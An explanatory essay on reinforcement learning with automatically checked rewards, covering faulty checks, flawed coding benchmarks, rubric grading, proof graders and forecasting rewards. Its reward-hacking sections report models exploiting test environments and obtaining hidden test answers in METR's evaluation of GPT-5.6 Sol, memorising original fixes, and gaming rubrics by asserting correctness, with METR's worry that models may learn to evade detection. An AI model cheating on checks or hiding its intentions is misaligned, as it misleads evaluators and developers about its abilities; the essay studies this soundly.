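Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all of these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with.

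The law also leaves out how a model gets its first success. The prime factors of a huge number are easy to check, but a model that guesses them will practically never earn a reward, and a wrong guess usually gives no hint of how close it was. Wei's fifth condition helps where it applies. In one of his examples, the task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Any valid arrangement gets a score, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a better one, so a program can improve step by step without first finding the best answer. Google's AlphaEvolve has made progress on this kind of problem by guessing and checking on a large scale.

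### When the check makes mistakes

A check can reject a right solution, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how much of this RLVR can tolerate. Let the true-positive rate, TPR, be the share of right solutions that the check accepts, and the false-positive rate, FPR, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Training with GRPO improves the model if

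TPR − FPR > 0.

If the difference is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

Right solutions get a positive average advantage only if they pass the check more often than wrong ones, meaning its true positive rate (TPR) must exceed its false positive rate (FPR). This follows from the calculation Wen and colleagues applied to correct and flawed reasoning, with TPR and FPR in place of α and β.

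Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and the check accepts 70% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so right attempts get an average advantage of +1.04 and wrong ones get −0.12. The model improves even though 72% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, because a right attempt is more likely to pass than a wrong one.

If the check instead accepts 40% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, the average advantage becomes −0.18 for right solutions and +0.02 for wrong ones, and the model gradually unlearns what it could do. Tests based on a faulty reference program could have this effect, since programs that repeat the fault would be more likely to pass.

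Rad and colleagues conclude that errors affect how fast the model learns but not how good it eventually becomes, as long as the difference is positive. In the first example, training starts out about a third as fast as it would with a perfect check, and the slowdown grows later. With a perfect check, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the square of the training time, so reducing it a hundredfold takes ten times as much training. If the check rejects some right solutions, the same reduction takes a hundred times as much training.

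Rad and colleagues tested the condition by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and corrupting the rewards at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. This is good evidence for the threshold but less convincing on final accuracy, because the model went through the training problems only twice. Random errors are also a mild test. Rad and colleagues warn that checks written by AI can be wrong in systematic ways, and they expect tests to get worse as programming problems get harder, until passing has almost no connection with being correct.

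A check must be much more accurate to recognize a discovery than to train a model. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the check accepts every right solution and 1% of wrong ones. The difference between those acceptance rates is 0.99, which makes the check nearly ideal for training. But only about one in 11 of the attempts it accepts is right, and somebody has to find out which. A search through thousands of attempts at an open problem therefore needs a check with almost no false positives, like Lean's kernel.

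### How often tests for code are wrong

Programs with tests are in the middle of the ranking, and OpenAI has measured how good such tests are. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before programmers made the change. The model edits the code without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes.

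Three experts had reviewed each task before it entered SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 and found that 35.5% had tests that enforce details of one particular solution, and 18.8% had tests for functions that the description does not mention. OpenAI picked these tasks because they were hard to solve, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. The flawed tasks number about 82, which is at least 16% of the set's 500.

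In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", the name used in the original programmers' fix. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the programmers fixed at the same time.

Tests like these reward imitation again, because a model can pass them reliably only by writing what the human programmers wrote. The easiest way to do that is to remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its chain of thought which version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description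 for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the set's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers found 34.1% broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would therefore have scored between 66% and 73%. The leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks.

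Some of those passes were possible because the tests covered too little of the requested feature to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

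Both sets are for testing models, not training them, and a company may take more care over its training tasks. But training tasks built automatically from old software projects are likely to have similar flaws. Overly strict tests would mostly waste computation, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. Overly lenient tests are more dangerous because they reward wrong programs.

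### Reward hacking

The condition TPR − FPR > 0 treats the two rates as fixed, but training can change them. Suppose that right solutions pass 90% of the time, ordinary wrong ones pass 10% of the time, and one rare kind of wrong solution always passes. The check looks excellent at first, but the model gets the highest possible reward by producing the rare kind every time. Once nine in ten of its wrong attempts are of that kind, the false-positive rate is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 91%, which is above the true-positive rate, so the same check now makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift in this way as the model changes.

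A longer training run is more likely to hit on such a flaw. If one attempt in 100,000 exploits it, a developer who reads a few hundred answers will probably never see it, but a run of 5.3 million answers, like R1-Zero's, would include about 53 cases. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, so such a case counts most on the hardest problems, where it may be the only answer in its group to pass. A more capable model increases the risk, because the skills that help it write software also help it find faults in the software that checks its work.

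METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw how much this can distort a measurement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. To measure a model's *time horizon*, METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks, scores each task's difficulty by how long people take, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

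| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same attempts. METR does not consider any of them robust. Few of its tasks are long enough to produce a robust estimate, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

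If an automatic check had set the reward and nobody had looked for cheating, these attempts would have counted as successes, and training would have made them more common. METR's evaluation can't show whether RLVR taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, because METR did not compare versions of the model with different training. METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

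Better detection is only a partial remedy, because a developer who penalizes the cheating it catches also rewards the cheating it misses. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior was easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training could push a model to hide its intentions.

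### At most one bit per attempt

Even a flawless check may tell the model very little. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). A result that can only be pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. If the model succeeds with probability p, an attempt yields on average

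H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 when p is 0.5, but only 0.08 when p is 0.01, because the failure was almost certain anyway.

Next-token prediction provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 65,000 takes 16 bits, but much of the text is predictable to a model that has already learned a lot, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of the training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is graded, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens.

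Suppose that a model uses 1,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the task, and that the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour task then takes 600,000 tokens. With a budget of 6 million tokens, the developer gets

one-minute tasks: 6,000 attempts, at most 6,000 bits

ten-hour tasks: 10 attempts, at most 10 bits.

The budget for ten-hour tasks covers only ten attempts, less than one group of 16 answers. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, those ten yield less than one bit in total. Predicting 6 million tokens of text would provide about 18 million bits at Ord's rate. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has made a similar argument, stresses that reinforcement learning gets few samples for the computation it uses and that, for most of training, each sample also carries little information.

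Other tasks are slow because they depend on physical processes. A model can write 600,000 tokens in much less than ten hours, but generating text faster doesn't shorten a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that bits differ in value. Whether a solution worked is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment usually isn't. The limit also matters less if training mainly sharpens existing abilities. Picking the best of a million strategies that the base model already has takes only about 20 bits in principle, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Building a new skill from nothing could take vastly more. Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches a narrow skill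 in great depth, and he expects models to gain less in areas their developers did not train.

### Getting more out of each attempt

Partial rewards can carry more information than pass or fail. If a program faces ten tests and the reward is the number it passes, there are 11 possible scores, which can carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Ord accepts this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine scale. Partial rewards can also favor the wrong approach, because a program that passes nine of the ten tests may be one line away from correct or may rest on an idea that can never pass the tenth.

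Grading each step could provide more information. If a developer could divide the ten-hour task into 600 one-minute steps and check each one, an attempt would yield up to 600 bits, as many per token as the one-minute tasks. Lean does something like this for proofs, since it identifies the step that fails. For most long projects, though, someone has to decide what a good intermediate step looks like. A wrong decision penalizes unusual routes to a good result, which a model needs to find to go beyond human practice.

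A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's essay offers a third possibility. AlphaGo's network learned to match its own search, so it received hundreds of bits per attempt rather than only the game's result. This describes AlphaGo Zero better than the original AlphaGo. But the search relied on an exact simulation of the game, which a ten-hour project usually lacks.

Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model is run. Ord concludes that large increases in training will soon become impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability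 falls quickly. Both points are fair, and the shortage of data limits how much anyone can conclude from Ord's ratio.

### What the growth in task length shows

METR's measurements show progress on long tasks speeding up, even if such tasks teach models little. When Ord published his argument in October 2025, he cited a doubling time of seven months for the time horizon, or a factor of 3.3 a year. In November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year. By the same account, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

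The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

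This growth is strong evidence that sparse rewards haven't stopped progress so far. It doesn't refute Ord's calculation, because models could improve at long tasks without learning much from them, for example if developers train on short tasks whose skills carry over, start from better base models or let the models work for longer.

METR's tasks also favor the work that RLVR trains. As Understanding AI points out, they are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

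Success rates on real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, which is far short of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to benchmarks that a program can score, because these favor clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

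Naam also uses the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time to argue that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend. At lower success rates, progress looks faster. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Success also varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Code is comparatively easy to test, so what these agents do well must depend on more than how easily a program can check the result.

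## Building rewards for work that has no answer key

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than half of language model use is open-ended, such as writing, advice and explanation. A program can't check such work against an answer key or tests. For premise 4 to hold there, developers need another source of reward. If people supply it, the imitation ceiling may return, as Silver and Sutton warned about human ratings.

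### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer likely

Many questions in law or chemistry have a known answer that can be worded in several ways, and a simple program can't reliably tell whether two wordings agree. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison. Their model writes only its chain of thought z for a question x. The training program then attaches the reference answer y* and reads off how probable the model finds it:

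R = π_θ(y*|x, z).

Suppose that one chain of thought gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. Ordinary RLVR would sample one answer after each and might, by chance, reward only the worse chain. The new reward is the probability itself, which matches the average reward RLVR would give over many samples. The match is exact only if a single wording counts as correct. The new reward also distinguishes a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.001, where a group of 16 sampled answers would usually all be wrong and provide no training signal.

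With about 61,000 training questions from many fields, the new method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Using a separate model to compare answers instead raised the score to 65.9%. The new method's gain was 10.3 points in mathematics but only 5.9 in law and 3.9 in health.

Zhou and colleagues kept only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. A long answer can be worded well in many ways, and each wording is very improbable. *RLPR* (2025) scores the probability token by token and drops the length limit, but a high score still means that the model assigns high probability to one particular text. With short answers, humans limit the model only through the answer key, as they did for R1-Zero, but with long answers the reward comes closer to rewarding imitation of the reference text.

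### Generating tasks together with their checks

Developers can also create tasks that come with a way to check solutions, as He and colleagues did when they had a model write puzzle programs. The same model reviewed the programs and kept those that could verify a solution without a stored answer, or whose puzzles were easy for a computer but hard to do by hand. The team also removed programs whose puzzles did not get harder when the difficulty setting rose.

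Training on these puzzles also improved the model's mathematics, although the training included no mathematics data. The model's score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on school word problems and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. Training on more kinds of puzzle helped even when the total number of puzzles stayed the same.

These checks compute the answer instead of asking a person, so they don't bring back the human limit. But they only add more checkable tasks. Nobody knows how to write a program that verifies legal advice, so progress there would depend entirely on skills carrying over from puzzles.

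### Grading against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria by which a model grades work that has no single right answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model read a reference answer to each question and write 7 to 20 criteria. A grading model then decides which of them a response meets. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

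r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Ordinary RLVR is the special case of a rubric-based reward in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct. Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall at 0.9.

Suppose a man asks what to do about his father, who has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes. Here is a possible rubric, with grades for two responses.

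| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them to call an ambulance at once | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Mentions a possible heart attack | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Suggests noting when the pain began | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting that the father drive to hospital | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.6/2.9 ≈ 0.90 | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 |

Response B also tells the father to take a double dose of his blood-pressure tablets while he waits, which could make his blood pressure fall dangerously. No criterion mentions tablets, so the grader has made no mistake, and GRPO would still make B more probable and A less probable. A doctor could add a fifth criterion to cover this, but couldn't write one for every harmful thing a response might include.

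Rubrics nevertheless worked better than the alternatives Gunjal and colleagues tried. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. In this comparison, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of using the formula.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
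| Grader scores the response with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader compares it with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitation did worst, which supports the general case for rewards. But GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well with that one grader.

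A rubric brings back part of the human limit because it rewards only what its writer knew to ask for. A treatment that no expert has thought of gets no credit. Making the rubrics without reference answers lowered the score by almost four points, so their benefit depended partly on the knowledge in those answers.

### The argument that judging is easier than producing

A judge doesn't have to be able to do the work. An editor can often tell which of two chapters is better without being able to write either. Suppose a judge at the human level compares many of a model's attempts and rewards the better ones. Training makes attempts like those more common, and the judge then picks the best of the improved batch. After enough rounds, the model might produce better-than-human work that the judge can recognize as excellent but could never have produced.

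*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives two reasons why judging work can be easier than producing it. Recognizing a name in a list is easier than recalling it, and some tasks have the asymmetry of verification that Wei describes. The paper also notes that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, and the argument depends on this.

Motwani and colleagues make this idea measurable. They say a model has a *generation–verification gap* if V_N − G > 0 for some N, where G is the average quality of its responses and V_N is the average quality of the one it picks as best out of N. They tested two Qwen3 models on short fiction, using GPT-5.2 to score quality. The stories the models picked scored higher on average than their ordinary ones even at N = 2, and the advantage grew with N. However, any model that picks slightly better than chance meets this definition,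 even if it judges stories badly and writes them even less well.

How good the judge must be depends on how training affects its accuracy. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge picks the best of N candidates, and the expected gain is ρ times that of a perfect judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. With 4,096 candidates and normally distributed quality, a perfect judge gains about 3.6 standard deviations and a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains about 1.8, so a mediocre judge can still improve a model's output substantially. The paper still argues that a model cannot surpass its judge's ability to tell good work from bad. The simulation alone doesn't show this because it keeps ρ fixed, whereas in training the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, which lowers ρ.

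Two experiments support the first part of the argument, that a producer can improve by learning from a judge no better than itself. Motwani and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model compare every pair of stories in a group on a single criterion. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight. In human evaluations, the trained 4-billion-parameter model won 70.5% of comparisons with its starting version.

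*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to research plans. The grader was also a frozen copy of the starting model, but it had a rubric that the model being trained could not see. Another model had extracted the rubric from a published paper on the same question. Experts in machine learning spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. In a separate test on a smaller model, imitating reference plans cut the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. The reference plans met only 24.1%, but they were vague summaries written by a model, so outscoring them does not show that the trained model outdid the scientists.

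Neither experiment tests the argument's conclusion. Both teams' human evaluators compared a trained model with its earlier version, not with good human writers or researchers. Goel and colleagues' rubrics also contain what each paper's researchers had learned by doing the work. A plan that improved on the paper in a way those researchers had missed would get no credit for that improvement.

### Where the argument fails

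The same judge helps less as the model it grades gets stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to filter the answers of models of different strengths and found the largest benefit for weak and middling ones. GPT-4o was good at rejecting these models' errors and still accepted enough of their correct answers. At the extreme, the judge can't assess the work at all. No one could have graded the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it, so without Lean to check it, the proof would have earned no reliable reward.

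Writing a rubric is a kind of producing, because the writer has to think of everything that belongs on it, whereas applying it is judgement. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about any list of what counts as acceptable. It cites evidence that model-written rubrics are much worse than human ones, and that models fall short in forming the criteria, not in applying them. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, but only when the model had reference answers to work from.

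A grader may also share the producer's blind spots, especially if it is a copy of the same model. During Goel and colleagues' training, the self-grader gave the plans increasingly favorable ratings for efficient use of money and effort. Efficiency ratings from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used for the rewards, fell. The human experts' judgments matched Claude's, in that they preferred the trained model's plans overall but judged its plan the more feasible one only 36.4% of the time.

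### How long training helps before the scores diverge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the training grader's scores drift from the better judgement of a panel of three leading models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel then regraded the responses on the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit all three panel models rejected.

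With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The most common was giving full credit to a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. If graders of such different strength make similar mistakes, a panel of models may share some of them.

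Several studies report the step at which training stopped helping. A step involves a different amount of training in each study, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Grader used for training | Measure of quality | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | Peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | Still improving at the end |
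| Goel and colleagues | Copy of the starting model | Claude 4 Sonnet | Diverged at about step 120 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Fixed rubric | GPT-5.2 | Levelled off within a few hundred steps |
| Motwani and colleagues | New criterion every 100 steps | GPT-5.2 | Still improving after 1,000 steps |

All of these reference judges are models or rubrics, so they give only indirect evidence of when experts would disagree with the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel members agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with one another. Goel and colleagues found much weaker agreement on whole research plans. The majority verdict of their three models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They asked the experts only once, about the version from step 100, which they chose because the scores diverged soon afterwards.

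A better grader doesn't solve the problem of the blood-pressure tablets. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that had trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare it with its starting version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out, though they did not test this by changing the weights.

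Later work finds similar faults. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model earned credit by asserting that its answer was correct. At one point in training, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer be used to rank them. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) show in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that the total score can rise while some aspects of quality fall. They compare responses separately on each aspect, so that thorough coverage can't make up for bad reasoning, and they report steadier improvement. Where part of the work does have an answer key, developers can combine the rubric reward with one based on the key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a case in which the combination did better than either reward alone.

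### Proof graders that improve with the prover

A grader that stays the same while the model it grades improves will eventually fall behind. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains the two together on proofs written in ordinary language, which R1's training had left out.

One team began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to proofs with minor gaps and 0 to fatally flawed ones. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's prediction.

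A grader could earn this reward by predicting the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After they added the meta-verifier's verdict to the reward, the average quality of the first grader's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before.

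The prover then trains on the grader's scores. It also has to grade its own proof, and the reward, provided the format is right, is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-review).

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and scores 0. If the prover admits this and describes the flaw well, it gets a reward of 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, the accuracy of its self-score is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0, and it gets no reward. The prover therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a much higher one for finding and repairing it.

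As the prover improves, its proofs contain mistakes that are harder to find, and the grader trains on those proofs. To label a new proof, the system runs many independent reviews and has the meta-verifier check every fault they report. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults in any review, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

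More reviews help only with flaws that the grader can sometimes detect. If a single review detects a flaw 10% of the time, the probability that at least one of 64 independent reviews detects it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%. If the grader can't detect the flaw, all 64 reviews will pass the proof. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, which makes undetectable flaws less of a concern for contest problems but not for research-level mathematics.

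The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the top human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the model's own grader. The system needed a lot of computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 reviews of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. The Putnam problems were also already public.

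This is the best evidence so far for the argument from judging. The expert marks taught the grader to recognise gaps in proofs, and a prover trained on that grader outscored every human entrant in a contest for undergraduates. The experts' own ability didn't obviously limit the prover, because a person who can spot a gap can reject a bad proof without being able to find a good one. Proofs are unusually well suited to this method, though, because anyone can point to a fault in a proof, and mathematicians nearly always agree once they see it. A meta-verifier for business plans would have to decide whether an alleged weakness is real, which may be as hard as judging the plan itself.

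### Letting events decide

Forecasts can be scored without a judge of quality because the answer eventually becomes known. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become prime minister of a country by a given date. The events had already happened, so the answers were available without waiting.

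The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. Its score, a version of the Brier score that forecasters use, is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p. With p = 0.3, reporting 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, and reporting 0.9 scores −0.27. The model therefore does best by reporting its real confidence.

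Trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct answer given with low confidence earned so little. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for every correct answer, and the share fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, q, so the model still maximizes its expected score by reporting its confidence accurately. Their 8-billion-parameter model then had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions about later events.

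News articles often reveal the answer. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first selection contained it, and a model trained without the cleaning steps became worse at forecasting. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence, so their reward also shapes how the model does its research. Filters block anything from after each question's cutoff date.

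Rewarding outcomes removes the human limit more completely than any rubric can, because a forecaster earns a higher reward for seeing what every expert missed. But each outcome is partly luck. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning can produce the right answer half the time, so Chandak and colleagues mostly use open-ended questions. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize what happened.

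Outcomes are also known only for the decisions people actually made. If a model recommends a different treatment and no doctor tries it, there is no result to reward. Training a model on the consequences of its advice would mean following that advice, including the bad advice it gives early in training. Goel and colleagues give this as a reason for grading research plans without carrying them out, since such trial and error in medicine would be wasteful and ethically doubtful.

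## How far ability extends beyond mathematics and code

If practice on mathematics and code makes a model better at reasoning in general, some of the improvement could carry over to medicine, law or politics, where good checks are scarce. Researchers call this *transfer*. With enough transfer, premise 4 could hold even in fields where nobody can build a reliable reward.

### What training on mathematics does for other work

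Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly at other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains to other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

The 20 models differed in many other respects, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. The team trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions, filtered for correct answers, and another with RLVR. The scores below are percentages.

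| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

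The two copies ended up about equally good at contest mathematics, but imitation damaged several unrelated abilities. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the model trained by imitation scattered words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" through its response, a habit it had learned from long mathematical solutions. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it is less likely to change how the model writes about other subjects.

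The table probably overstates how much ability carries over. Across the science, programming, planning and medical tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 30% to 51%. (The paper prints 60%, but its own four scores average 51%.) Two thirds of that gain comes from the planning test, where the base model scored 10.7%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 54.3% on the same test. Huan and colleagues' lower figure may well reflect answers that the scoring program could not read, in which case the model's gain on this test came mostly from learning to present its answers in a readable form. Without the planning test, the average gain falls from 21 points to about 10.

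Cheng and colleagues then repeated the mathematics training on two base models, using the same problems and reward for both. Qwen's scores rose on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and fell on six, while the scores of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT rose on four and fell on ten. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Training by imitation did worse overall, lowering all 14 of Gemma's scores and ten of Qwen's.

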